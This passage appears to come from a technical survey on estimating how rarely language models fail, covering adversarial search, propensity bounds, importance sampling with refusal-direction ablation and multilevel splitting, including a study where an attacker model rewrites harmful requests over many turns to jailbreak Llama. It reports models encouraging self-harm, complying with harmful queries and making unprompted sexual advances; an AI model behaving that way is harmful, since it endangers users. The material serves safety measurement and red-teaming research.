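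Generated test scenarios have the same limitation. Anthropic's Bloom tool writes scenarios for a chosen behaviour and reports an "elicitation rate", the share of test runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for that behaviour. The rate is useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, but it will be higher for the same model if the generator writes more provocative scenarios.

If a search finds an input x*, the base rate p is at least D(x*), the probability of that input in deployment, but this bound is usually tiny. If a message is 50 tokens long and each token has a 1 in 10 chance of following the ones before it, the message has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. A million different messages of this kind would together raise the lower bound to only 10⁻⁴⁴. The bound is larger for inputs that many people send word for word, such as popular templates, and a developer can count those in the log.

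Failed searches are also hard to interpret. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the attempts aren't random draws and the search may have covered the wrong inputs. Some triggers, such as an input with one particular hash value, also provide no signal that a search is getting closer.

Wu and Hilton draw the same distinction between estimating a failure's probability and the standard remedy of finding a bad input and training on it. Training on the inputs found may well make a model safer, but the remaining bad inputs could still account for almost all of the original probability of failure.

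### From realistic prompts to a lower bound

Many searches only accept fluent text, which brings their results closer to what users write, but each individual prompt is still unlikely. If each of 50 tokens in a string of gibberish has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the string has a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰. The fluent message above is 200 orders of magnitude more likely, but at 10⁻⁵⁰ it still adds almost nothing to p.

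Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies AI systems, tried in 2025 to estimate a rate from such a search. Its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page, describes a "propensity bound", a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers meet criteria written in ordinary language. Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts that raise this bound, and found that open models sometimes encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming messages. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on this work, Schwettmann explains that the bound also helps the search. Very rare behaviours give the agents almost no reward to learn from, but sampling answers from a separate model provides a smoother signal.

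For a yes-or-no behaviour, a bound of this type works as follows. Fix a prompt, let P(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let S be the set of answers that show the behaviour. Take a second distribution q that produces only answers in S. Averaging P(y)/q(y) over draws from q gives the total probability of the answers that q can produce, which is at most P(S). Since the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms,

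log P(S) ≥ E over q of [ log P(y) − log q(y) ].

Researchers can estimate the right-hand side from q's answers, even if the model itself shows the behaviour only once in millions of attempts. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's own answers in S to q's. It is zero only if q produces the variants of the behaviour in the same proportions as the model does.

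In practice, the gap can be huge. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to compare artificial examples of rare behaviours with real ones. When asked what "get sandbagged" means, the model used a particular swear word in about 1 in 17,800 answers. The table shows the gap for three ways of producing such answers, and the resulting lower bound, which is the true rate multiplied by e^(−gap).

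| Source of the answers | Gap (KL divergence) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on its own rare answers | 4.3 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| System prompt selected from several candidates | 25.2 | 6 in 10¹⁶ |
| Steering | 47.3 | 2 in 10²⁵ |

All three bounds are valid, but the best is 74 times too low and the other two are useless as estimates. Steering produced the behaviour, but not in its natural form. The steered example that Xun and colleagues print is mostly a string of broken words with swearing in it, while the natural one is an ordinary explanation that happens to contain the word.

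Building the fine-tuned model took about 3.7 million model runs. The same number of random draws would contain about 200 of the rare answers, enough to estimate their rate to within about 7%, so counting them in random draws was the better method for this behaviour. Xun and colleagues found no method in their benchmark that both used little compute and was faithful to the natural examples, and they expect the methods to do worse on harder behaviours.

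These results all concern answers to a fixed prompt. For the base rate, the same inequality would need inputs in place of answers:

log p ≥ E over q of [ log D(x) − log q(x) ],

with q producing only inputs that switch the state off. No published study appears to have computed this for an internal state. It requires a value for D(x), which nobody has for real traffic, although a language model that simulates users could supply one for a stand-in. It also requires far more variety than a list of successful prompts. If q picks evenly from a million messages with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ each, the bound is again only 10⁻⁴⁴.

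Schwettmann acknowledges that Transluce's search techniques find situations without showing how likely those situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring behaviour on real user data where available, or building realistic user simulators.

### What a search is good for

A search can find causes that are too rare for a scan to catch, and it can start before a product has any users.

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open models for single prompts that lead to unexpected behaviour, and collected more than 1,300 patterns and 175,000 transcripts. They include two behaviours that few people would have thought to test for. One model made a sexual advance to someone asking how to clean grout, and another answered an English question about ethics in Russian.

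For each pattern, the researchers sampled many answers to estimate how often the behaviour appears, and the rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%. These rates apply to prompts selected by a search, so a behaviour that appears in nearly every answer may still be very rare in deployment if people hardly ever send such prompts.

Searches also exploit flaws in the measure they optimise. An early version of the self-harm judge in Chowdhury and colleagues' project scored advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the team had to keep refining the judges with human feedback. A search for low refusal scores would probably also find text that lowers the score without stopping the model from refusing. Sampling several answers to each input the search finds would catch many of these cases.

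Once a finding passes that check, a developer can look for its cause and use the log to measure how much that cause adds to the off-rate, as they would for an unusual language or format.

It is difficult to work out which feature of a prompt found by search matters. Chowdhury and colleagues don't know why the model answered the English question in Russian, so nobody can yet say what to count in a log. Even without an explanation, a developer can use such prompts as starting points for a sampler that draws similar text far more often than users write it and then corrects for the oversampling.

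## How does importance sampling make a rare state countable?

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution called the proposal, in which off-events are common, and then weights each input to correct for the difference. If the proposal produces an input 1,000 times as often as users do, each appearance of that input counts as one thousandth.

### The identity

Let q(x) be the probability that the proposal produces input x. The base rate is a sum over all inputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

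p = Σ D(x) × 1[ s(x) ≤ τ ] = Σ q(x) × (D(x)/q(x)) × 1[ s(x) ≤ τ ].

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q, so we can estimate p by drawing n inputs from q, giving each off-event input the weight w(x) = D(x)/q(x) and every other input zero, and averaging all n weights. The estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every off-event input that users can.

Suppose the true rate p is 1 in a million, and half of the proposal's draws are off-events, in the same relative proportions as the off-events in real traffic. Every off-event input then has q(x) = ½ × D(x)/p, so its weight D(x)/q(x) is 2p, or 2 in a million. A run of 100 draws contains about 50 off-events, give or take 5, so the estimate is about 1 in a million with a standard error of about 10%. Naive sampling needs about 100 million draws to reach the same error.

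This proposal is an ideal, since writing down its q(x) requires knowing p already. Real proposals only approximate it.

### When the proposal misses part of the event

Suppose 90% of the off-event probability belongs to messages in one language, and the proposal never produces any of them. It covers the other 10% as well as before. The weights are 0.2 in a million, and the estimate is 1 in 10 million, again with a sampling error of about 10%. The estimate is ten times too low, but we couldn't tell from the samples, because the weights are all equal and repeated runs agree.

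A proposal that rarely produces these messages isn't much better. If it produces one in every 10,000 draws, the estimate is unbiased, but hardly any single run of 100 draws comes close to the true rate. 99% of runs contain none of these messages and still give an estimate of about 1 in 10 million. The other 1% contain a message with a weight of 0.009, which raises the estimate to about 90 times the true rate.

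A common safeguard is to mix the original distribution into the proposal. If one draw in ten comes from D, q(x) is at least D(x)/10, so no weight can exceed 10. But those draws include the missing messages no more often than naive sampling would. Adversarial search can help more, because it may reveal causes that the proposal should cover.

### Weight collapse

Even when a proposal covers everything, small mismatches add up over a long text. The weight of a text is a product of one probability ratio per token, so the logarithm of the weight is a sum. Suppose a proposal produces off-events of 200 tokens each, and the log-ratio varies independently across tokens with a standard deviation of 0.2. The two probabilities for each token are then close, usually within about 20% of each other, but the variance of the log-weight is 200 × 0.2² = 8.

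The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted draws would be as informative:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size equals the number of draws, n, when all weights are the same, and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. If the log-weights are roughly normal with variance v, the effective sample size is about n × e^(−v). With a variance of 8, 10,000 off-events give an effective sample size of only about 3, since e⁸ is about 3,000. With 400 tokens, the variance is 16, and it takes about 9 million off-events to reach an effective sample size of 1.

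Computing n_eff from the sample may not reveal the problem. The proposal rarely produces the inputs with the largest weights, so a run of 10,000 will usually contain none of them, and the computed n_eff will be well above 3.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of draws needed is roughly e^K, where K is the KL divergence of the proposal from the target. For a rare event, the target is the set of off-event inputs in their real proportions, so

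K = average of log [ D(x) / (p × q(x)) ] over off-event inputs from real traffic.

Naive sampling has q = D, so K is log(1/p) and the rule gives 1/p draws. The ideal proposal above has K = log 2, which gives 2 draws. An estimate starts to be usable at these sample sizes, and a precise one takes more draws.

The estimate is probably too low if it uses far fewer than e^K draws, according to a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis that *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates for rare events. A poor proposal will therefore tend to make a model look safer than it is.

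*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) also gives a stricter rule based on the chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to n_eff. In the 200-token example, this rule requires about 3,000 off-events, compared with about 55 under the KL rule. It controls the mean squared error, which a few very large weights can dominate. The KL rule instead controls the average absolute error, which can be moderate even when the mean squared error is infinite.

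A large mismatch can make importance sampling need more draws than naive sampling. In the swearing example that Xun and colleagues studied, the divergence for the selected system prompt was at least 25, so under the rule importance sampling would need at least 70 billion draws, compared with about 18,000 for naive sampling. For the fine-tuned copy of the model, the divergence was about 3, so it would need a few hundred draws at most, not counting the runs needed to build the copy.

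### Importance sampling for answers

Most work on language models has applied importance sampling to answers rather than inputs. Answers are easier because the model defines their distribution and gives the exact probability of each one. If the proposal is an altered copy of the model, it also gives exact probabilities, so researchers can compute every weight.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) holds the query fixed and estimates how often a model's sampled answer is harmful. The proposal distribution is the same model with its refusal direction partly removed. Steering alone can't measure a rate, but it is useful here because the importance weights correct for its effect.

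Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the original model. At each token, the proposal blends the steered model's probabilities with the original's. After a chosen number of tokens, it switches to the original model entirely, so the remaining tokens have a ratio of 1 and add nothing to the variance of the log-weight. In the 200-token example, switching after 20 tokens would cut the variance from 8 to 0.8 and raise the effective number of off-events, out of 10,000, from 3 to about 4,500. Early switching should suit refusal well, since a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses.

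Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful queries. They chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point using a tenth of the queries, then applied the same settings to all of them. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per query, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, ten thousand samples contain only about one harmful answer, and the researchers excluded queries whose samples contained none. A query with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would usually be excluded, and if it were kept, the ordinary samples would overstate its rate at least tenfold. Some published estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for Microsoft's Phi-4 on a query about making someone feel inferior because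 of their gender. That estimate may be right, but a proposal that misses the model's usual way of failing would also produce a very low estimate.

Rewording that query as "What are ways to belittle someone based on their gender?" raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. Across 309 queries with 25 rewordings each, harmless-looking changes often moved the probability by several orders of magnitude. The average over wordings can therefore depend almost entirely on a few of them, so estimating it requires sampling inputs as well as answers. Angell and colleagues suggest, as future work, building a model of ordinary users' prompts.

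In the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri also use a fixed set of prompts, a benchmark of 200 harmful requests. They blend Qwen 3 4B with a copy whose refusal direction has been removed, measure how often the blends comply, and extrapolate the trend to the original model. Importance sampling was one of the baselines this method beat.

Pernice and Aranguri took prompts with no compliant answer in 100 tries and tested whether each method could pick out those with at least one in 100,000. Their method did this as well as naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. The 30-fold figure in the paper's title refers to this test, not to the error of the estimated rate. Their importance-sampling baseline drew whole answers from the altered model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues used, so it was probably more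 prone to weight collapse.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimated much smaller probabilities, but for a much simpler problem. They had an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories write 100-token continuations of a single opening about a rhinoceros in a forest. The rare events were continuations with unusually high or low reading difficulty or probability, neither of which measures safety.

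Importance sampling draws continuations from a tilted distribution, proportional to P(y) × e^(−λφ(y)), where P(y) is the model's probability of continuation y, φ(y) is the measured property, and λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. The sampler cuts the current continuation at a random point, and the model writes a new ending. The sampler always accepts a change in the desired direction and sometimes accepts a change in the opposite direction. In an example from Dorman and colleagues' conference talk, where the tilt favours complicated text, a change that lowers the reading difficulty from 2.26 to 0.91 has an 87% chance of acceptance. Because the model writes the new ending itself, its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule when the length is fixed.

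The talk reports probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples. These values are too small to check by counting, so the researchers doubled the length of their runs as a partial check. Some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size, and the researchers conclude that those estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. They have yet to apply the method to a safety measure on a larger model.

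### Two ways to sample inputs

Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to inputs, which is closer to what the base rate requires. They made this possible by choosing artificial inputs, such as strings of English words drawn independently according to their frequency. The probability of such a string, G(x), is a product of known token probabilities, G₁(x₁) × G₂(x₂) × …, so the numerator of every weight is easy to compute. The rare event is a small language model predicting one particular next token, the target. M(x) is the target's logit, the score the model gives it before converting scores to probabilities.

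One of their samplers keeps the tokens independent but makes helpful ones more common. At position i, it draws token v with probability

q_i(v) ∝ G_i(v) × exp( g_i(v)/T ),

where g_i(v) estimates how much putting v at position i raises the target's logit, and T is a temperature. A high T keeps the proposal close to G, and a low T pushes it harder towards the target. The estimate g_i(v) comes from the gradient, the slope of the logit with respect to each token, averaged over many inputs.

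The sampler should average the gradients over inputs from q, but q depends on those gradients, so it alternates between computing gradients and updating q. It starts with q = G, draws a batch of 256 inputs, computes their gradients, updates q and repeats this 256 times. Each update gives recent batches more influence than old ones. Each batch produces an estimate of the rate, and the final estimate is the average of these.

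Suppose the word "poetic" has a probability of 0.001 at some position and a gradient score of 3, while all other words score 0. With T = 1, its probability under the proposal rises to 0.001 × e³ / (0.001 × e³ + 0.999), or about 0.02. The word then appears about 20 times as often, so each appearance multiplies the weight by about 1/20.

This sampler can't represent combinations of tokens. If the event happens only when the last two tokens are the same, no single token makes it more likely on its own, and the proposal can't favour matching pairs.

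Wu and Hilton's other sampler handles combinations by putting the logit of the whole input in the exponent:

q(x) ∝ G(x) × exp( M(x)/T ).

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits inputs in proportion to q. Each step picks a position at random, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and accepts the new input x′ with probability min(1, r), where

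r = [ q(x′) × φ(x | x′) ] / [ q(x) × φ(x′ | x) ].

Here φ(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Including it corrects for the gradient making some moves more likely to be proposed than their reversals. The unknown constant that makes q sum to 1 cancels out of r. The researchers run 32 walks in parallel, discard the early steps and keep about 65,000 inputs.

The constant doesn't cancel out of the weight, which is G(x)/q(x) = Z × exp(−M(x)/T), where Z is the average of exp(M(x)/T) over G. Wu and Hilton estimate Z from the same walks, so the estimated rate becomes a ratio of two sums:

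Σ exp(−M(x)/T) over inputs that trigger the event, divided by Σ exp(−M(x)/T) over all inputs kept.

Anyone implementing this should follow the formula in their text, because the last line of their pseudocode has the weight upside down.

### Replacing the logit with a state score

As an illustration, the same sampler could target an internal state, which no published study appears to have tried. An off-event is a low score rather than a high logit, so −s(x) takes the place of M(x):

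q(x) ∝ G(x) × exp( −s(x)/T ).

Like a logit, the projection onto a direction has a gradient, and a researcher can compute that gradient by running only the layers up to the one where the projection is measured.

Suppose the scores under G are normal, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is 0.5. The off-rate is about 1 in a million. For normal scores, the tilt lowers the mean by 4/T and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. With T = 0.42, the mean falls to about 0.5, so about half the draws are off-events. If Z were known, a relative error of 10% would take about 540 independent draws, more than the 100 in the ideal example because the weights vary among the off-events.

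But estimating Z from the same draws would fail here, because the sum over all inputs depends mostly on inputs with high scores, which this proposal almost never produces. The log-weights in that sum have a variance of about 23, far worse than in the collapse example, and the estimated rate would usually be too high. Dorman and colleagues avoid this by combining overlapping samples from a series of increasingly strong tilts. With ten equal steps, the log-weight variance between neighbouring tilts would fall to about 0.23.

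The sampler must also stay within contexts that call for refusal. Otherwise it will mostly find harmless requests, where a low refusal score is correct. One option is to reject any proposed input that a separate classifier labels as not requiring refusal. That gives an estimate of the conditional rate, but swapping words can easily make a harmful request harmless without changing the classifier's label. Reviewers should therefore label a sample of the off-events and count only those where refusal was called for. They would see far more candidates per hour than in a scan, since half the draws are off-events.

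A random walk can also stay near its starting point, producing variations of one kind of text while missing another. Starting walks from many different examples helps reveal this, but the walks still have to move between the kinds of text for each kind to be weighted correctly.

### Real traffic has no formula

Everything described so far requires the true probability of each input, which a log can't provide. Two long conversations may each appear once in a log even if one was a thousand times as likely as the other.

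A language model trained on users' messages would be a natural choice for the stand-in distribution, G, since it gives the probability of any text as a product of next-token probabilities.

Wu and Hilton's gradient sampler wouldn't work here without changes, because it requires independent tokens. Metropolis–Hastings would work, but changing one word alters the probability of everything after it, so the stand-in has to recompute those probabilities at each step. The sampler would also reject most single-word swaps, because the stand-in would assign the resulting text a low probability. Cutting a message at a random point and generating a new ending with the stand-in, as Dorman and colleagues do for answers, would keep the text fluent.

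The harder problem is that the stand-in may be wrong about the very messages that cause off-events. Suppose all off-events come from one kind of message, which users send once in a million messages, and the stand-in produces it a hundredth as often. Even a perfect sampler would give an estimate 100 times too low. Yet this error would lower the stand-in's average log-probability on real messages by only about 0.000004, too little for any ordinary test of a language model to detect.

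A sampler targeting low state scores could also make the opposite error, by finding gibberish in a stand-in and counting it as user text. When Dorman and colleagues pushed their model towards hard-to-read text, it produced a story in which a character's name turned into "ru" repeated dozens of times. The model gave such text a high probability, though no person would write it.

Eshra and colleagues found that the choice of stand-in can matter a lot, although they studied outputs rather than internal states. They turned random numbers into 40-token prompts using a chosen language model's vocabulary, then estimated how often another model's answer was at least 20,000 tokens long. For one Nvidia model, the rate was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts built from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. For a Mistral model, the same switch raised the rate from 1.9% to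 9.0%. The prompts were generated by a geometric rule rather than written by people, so two models trained on real chats would probably give closer estimates.

A developer with a log can partly test a stand-in at score thresholds that contexts cross often enough for a scan to measure. If 1 in 1,000 logged contexts fall below a threshold, about 1 in 1,000 generated ones should too. A large mismatch would rule the stand-in out. A close match would be encouraging, but it would be little evidence about causes that only matter at rates near 1 in a million.

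### Resampling the log

Importance sampling can avoid the stand-in by sampling unevenly from logged contexts. In a log of N contexts, uniform sampling picks each one with probability 1/N. If the developer instead picks context i with probability q_i, its weight is (1/N)/q_i, which can be computed without knowing how likely the text was. This works like stratified auditing, but with a separate sampling rate for each context instead of one for each stratum.

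Uneven sampling is useful when a quick screen can rank all the contexts but the full measurement is slow, for instance because it requires human labels or several sampled answers. Uneven sampling saves little work when the state score is the only measurement, since the developer may as well score the whole log.

But resampling can't produce text that isn't in the log. If 10 million logged contexts contain no off-event, every choice of q_i gives an estimate of zero, so resampling can't estimate a rate of 1 in a billion from a log this size. A stand-in, by contrast, can generate new text and assign it a probability.

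A compromise is to take the earlier turns of a conversation from the log and have a language model write only the last user message. The earlier turns keep their real distribution, and the weights depend only on the probability of the last message given those turns. This limits how much the model-written text can distort the estimate, especially in long conversations. But when a user sends only one message, the language model writes all of the user's text.

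## How does multilevel splitting reach very small rates?

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare event in stages, each fairly common among the texts that passed the previous stage. It only needs a stand-in distribution that can generate text. Importance sampling also needs the probability of every text it draws, and its weights become unreliable when the proposal distribution fits badly.

In 1951, Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described multilevel splitting for simulations of particles passing through a shield. Few particles get through a thick shield, so each time one reaches a certain depth, the simulation splits it into several copies that each count for less. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in 2001 to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader published a closely related method, adaptive multilevel splitting, in 2007. In 2019,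 Stefan Webb and colleagues used adaptive splitting to estimate how often random changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it.

### The algorithm

Take a series of falling thresholds, τ₁ > τ₂ > … > τ_L, where the last one is the off-threshold τ. Any context that scores at or below τ₂ also scores at or below τ₁, so the off-rate is a product:

p = Pr[ s(x) ≤ τ₁ ] × Pr[ s(x) ≤ τ₂ | s(x) ≤ τ₁ ] × … × Pr[ s(x) ≤ τ | s(x) ≤ τ_(L−1) ].

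Here x comes from the stand-in, so p is the stand-in's off-rate. A typical run goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 contexts from the stand-in and score them.
2. Set τ₁ so that the lowest-scoring tenth fall at or below it, and keep those 100.
3. Copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 contexts again.
4. Change each copy at random, using changes that preserve the stand-in's distribution, and undo any change that lifts the score above τ₁.
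5. Choose the next threshold from the new scores in the same way, and repeat until a tenth or more of the contexts score at or below τ.

If the run sets L − 1 thresholds before reaching τ, the estimate is 0.1^(L−1) times the share of the last population that scores at or below τ.

In the previous section's example, scores were normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the off-threshold was 0.5. Splitting would set its thresholds near 7.4, 5.3, 3.8, 2.6 and 1.5. About a tenth of the last population would score at or below 0.5, which gives an estimate of about 1 in a million.

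The same run estimates the rate at each intermediate threshold, so a researcher can report how the rate changes with the threshold. For example, about 1 in 10,000 stand-in contexts score below 2.6. Reviewers can also read examples of off-events from the last population.

### How large is the error?

If all the contexts were independent, the estimated share at level k would have a relative variance of (1 − p_k)/(N × p_k), where N is the number of contexts and p_k is the true share. The relative variances of independent factors roughly add up, so

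relative error ≈ √( Σ (1 − p_k)/(N × p_k) ).

With 1,000 contexts and six shares of 0.1, each term is 0.009, the sum is 0.054, and the relative error is about 23%. Naive sampling needs about 18.5 million draws to reach the same error. Splitting needs to score 5,500 contexts, with 1,000 at the start and 900 changed copies at each of the next five levels.

The table shows how many contexts each method has to score for a relative error of 10%, in this ideal case.

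| True rate | Naive sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 7,600 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 66,000 |

Real runs have larger errors because copies of the same survivor resemble each other. They form a cluster, like turns from one conversation, so the earlier cluster formula applies. With ten contexts per survivor and correlation ρ between them, the variance at each level after the first grows by a factor of 1 + 9ρ. For ρ = 0.5, this factor is 5.5, and the total error rises from 23% to about 51%. If the errors at different levels are also in the same direction, they add up instead of partly cancelling, and the total could reach about 120%.

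In the extreme case where no change succeeds, the run has 100 distinct contexts after one level, 10 after two and one after three, and the thresholds can't fall any further.

Making more changes to each copy weakens the correlation but takes more computation. With ten changes per copy at each level, the example would take about 46,000 model runs, still 400 times fewer than naive sampling. Researchers can check whether ten changes are enough by repeating the whole procedure from new starting contexts and comparing the estimates.

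### Moving text without leaving the level

Engineers usually describe a structure and its loads with continuous numbers, which a computer can change slightly. It is less obvious how to make a small change to text. One option, which Dorman and colleagues use on answers, is to cut the text at a random point, keep the opening and have a language model write a new ending.

If the stand-in writes the ending, this move preserves the stand-in's distribution. Write G for the stand-in's probabilities, and let texts x and x′ share an opening. For a given cut, the chance of having x and moving to x′ is

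G(opening) × G(old ending | opening) × G(new ending | opening).

Swapping the two endings leaves the product unchanged, so moves from x′ to x are as common as moves from x to x′, and the proportions stay the same. Rejecting every new text that scores above the threshold keeps this balance among the texts that remain. If text lengths vary and the cut is equally likely to fall anywhere in the text, the sampler should accept a change from length T to length T′ with probability min(1, T/T′).

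No published study appears to have used this move to estimate how often inputs switch off an internal state. It would be fairly simple to try, because it only requires the stand-in to write text and the tested model to read it. As with importance sampling, the sampler would have to reject texts that no longer call for refusal, so reviewers would still need to check the off-events it finds.

It is hard to choose where to cut. Cutting near the start produces an almost entirely new text, and at the fifth threshold in the example only 1 in 100,000 new texts scores low enough. Later cuts succeed more often but change little of the text. Texts therefore tend to keep their openings from level to level, and copies with the same opening stay correlated.

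Combining different kinds of moves can help. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (Zhang, Van den Broeck and Wang, 2026) applies splitting to cause-and-effect diagrams, which are discrete, like text. Its sampler alternates between changing a diagram's arrows and changing the strength of each arrow, because changing only one can leave it stuck. A text sampler could similarly alternate between new endings and single-word replacements, but the replacements would require the stand-in's probabilities.

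The same study handles several conditions at once by measuring how far each is from being met, putting these distances on a common scale, and using the largest as the score. This would suit a stricter definition of an off-event, in which several refusal scores s_i(x) must all be at or below their thresholds τ_i. The combined score would be the largest of (s_i(x) − τ_i)/κ_i, where κ_i is the scale of score i, and an off-event would occur when this score is zero or less.

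A developer with a log of contexts could rely less on the stand-in. If 1 in 10,000 contexts score below some threshold, a log of 10 million would contain about 1,000 of them. The developer could estimate that part of the rate from the log and use the stand-in only for the remaining factor, about 1 in 100 in the example. This hybrid still assumes that the stand-in is right about the far tail.

### Flat scores and separate routes

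Splitting can give a wrong estimate when many contexts have the same score. Suppose a probe's output is rounded to two decimals and 300 of the 1,000 contexts score exactly 0.00. All 300 tie for the lowest tenth, so all 300 survive. A program that always multiplies by 0.1, when the true share is 0.3, will make the estimate three times too low. Counting the actual survivors avoids this error, and using the probe's value before it is converted to a scale from 0 to 1 prevents most ties.

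A more serious problem, as in adversarial search, arises when only one exact string switches the state off and partial matches don't lower the score. The population then fills up with texts that score low for other reasons, and the run will probably miss the string.

Splitting can also miss part of the event, as a poor importance-sampling proposal does. Suppose most off-events come from one language that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the stand-in's messages. A starting population of 1,000 messages would include one in that language only about 1% of the time. A move that rewrites nearly the whole message would switch to that language only about once in 100,000 tries. Most runs would therefore find only off-events with other causes and give similar estimates that are far too low.

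Running the procedure separately for each known language or format, then weighting the results by each group's share, would fix this case, but it wouldn't help with causes that nobody has thought to separate.

### The closest published use on inputs

Eshra and colleagues come closest to the method described here. They apply subset simulation to prompts, so they estimate a rate over inputs, but their event is an overlong or repetitive answer rather than a low state score.

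A set of 200 random numbers determines each prompt, so the method can vary a prompt without editing its text directly. Each move changes these numbers slightly, using a rule that keeps them normally distributed. At each level, the method keeps the 100 of 1,000 prompts that lead to the longest or most repetitive answers.

For one Nvidia model, the first two thresholds were 637 and 1,267 tokens. In the population above 1,267 tokens, 93% of prompts led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or about 1 in 108. This suggests that once this model's answers get moderately long, most continue until they reach the limit.

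The smallest reported rate is about 1 in 4,300, for answers of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimating it took 3,700 model runs. The two closed models in the study sampled their answers at random, so their rates reflect randomness in both the inputs and the outputs.

As a check, Eshra and colleagues ran the method five times in each of four settings. In each setting, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from naive sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range these checks cover, which doesn't extend to rates nearly as low as 1 in a million. They also note that ties can bias their estimates, because their formula assumes that exactly a tenth of the prompts survive each level.

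### SCARCE: levels from a judge's hidden states

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses internal activations to define the levels, but the activations belong to a model that judges answers. It therefore estimates a rate over outputs, namely how often a model would give an unsafe answer if a fraction η of its users were attackers.

The tested model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another model attacked it by rewriting harmful requests for up to 20 turns. A third model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, scored the answers, and an answer counted as a jailbreak if its estimated probability of being unsafe was above 80%.

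They averaged the judge's last-layer activations over each answer and compressed them to 64 numbers. The score was the projection onto the direction along which these numbers varied most. Subset simulation estimated how often the score exceeded a high threshold, and a correction turned this into a jailbreak rate:

Pr[jailbreak] = Pr[high score] × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. Both come from labelled examples.

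For attacker fractions of at least 1 in 1,000, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates were much less certain than that, with intervals that extended 27.9% to either side on average. If the estimates and references were independent, even a perfect estimate would typically differ from its reference by around 11%. The match is probably this close because the correction uses labelled data from the same distribution as the references. It shows that the method can reproduce a reference rate, but is weaker evidence that either rate is accurate.

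The events are also rare only because the researchers multiplied the attacks' success rate, which was 5% to 25%, by η to get the rate for all users. They assume that ordinary users contribute almost no jailbreaks, but the base rate is about those users.

Wang and colleagues describe the samples at later levels as coming from a random walk restricted to high scores, but for the language-model experiments they don't specify what a step of the walk changes. If a step changes the text of an answer, every sample is something a model could write, but if it changes the 64 numbers directly, a sample may not correspond to any answer.

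The accuracy of their estimates depends heavily on the score. A distance-based score that worked well on images of handwritten digits was off by 56.6% on average for jailbreaks, and increasing the sample from 20,000 to 500,000 didn't correct its bias. When attackers are 1 in 1,000 users, the estimate doubles if a harmless user's answer is a thousandth as likely to cross the threshold as an attacker's. The correction also has to match the attack. When the researchers switched to another style of attack without relabelling, the estimates were about 40% too low.

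SCARCE has only a weak mathematical guarantee. If certain assumptions about the sampling hold, then with 95% confidence the estimate is no more than 20 times too high. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the estimate can be too low, which is the more dangerous error for safety.

On the digit images, SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of an earlier version of subset simulation, which overestimated the failure rate by a factor of 2.4. But the average failure rate was about 0.4%, which naive sampling can measure to within 10% using about 25,000 queries. The best scores required 660,000 to 715,000 queries per image.

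### GA-AMLS: moving activations instead of text

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid the problem of editing text by moving activations instead. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), estimates how often a small model's most likely next token is a particular target token, which is the problem Wu and Hilton posed. The score is the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero.

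The method first collects 65,536 final-layer activations from ordinary samples of the input distribution. It transforms them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then assumes a prior, π, in which each coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does.

Splitting starts from 2,000 of the collected activations. Each level keeps the highest-scoring 40%, copies them back up to 2,000, and gives every copy 900 chances to move. A proposed move from activation u is

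u′ = u + h × ∇ log π(u) + √(2h) × ξ,

where h is the step size and ξ is random normal noise. The middle term pulls the activation towards values that are common under the prior. The method rejects any move that takes the score below the current level, then accepts or rejects the rest by a Metropolis–Hastings rule that keeps the activations distributed according to π within the level.

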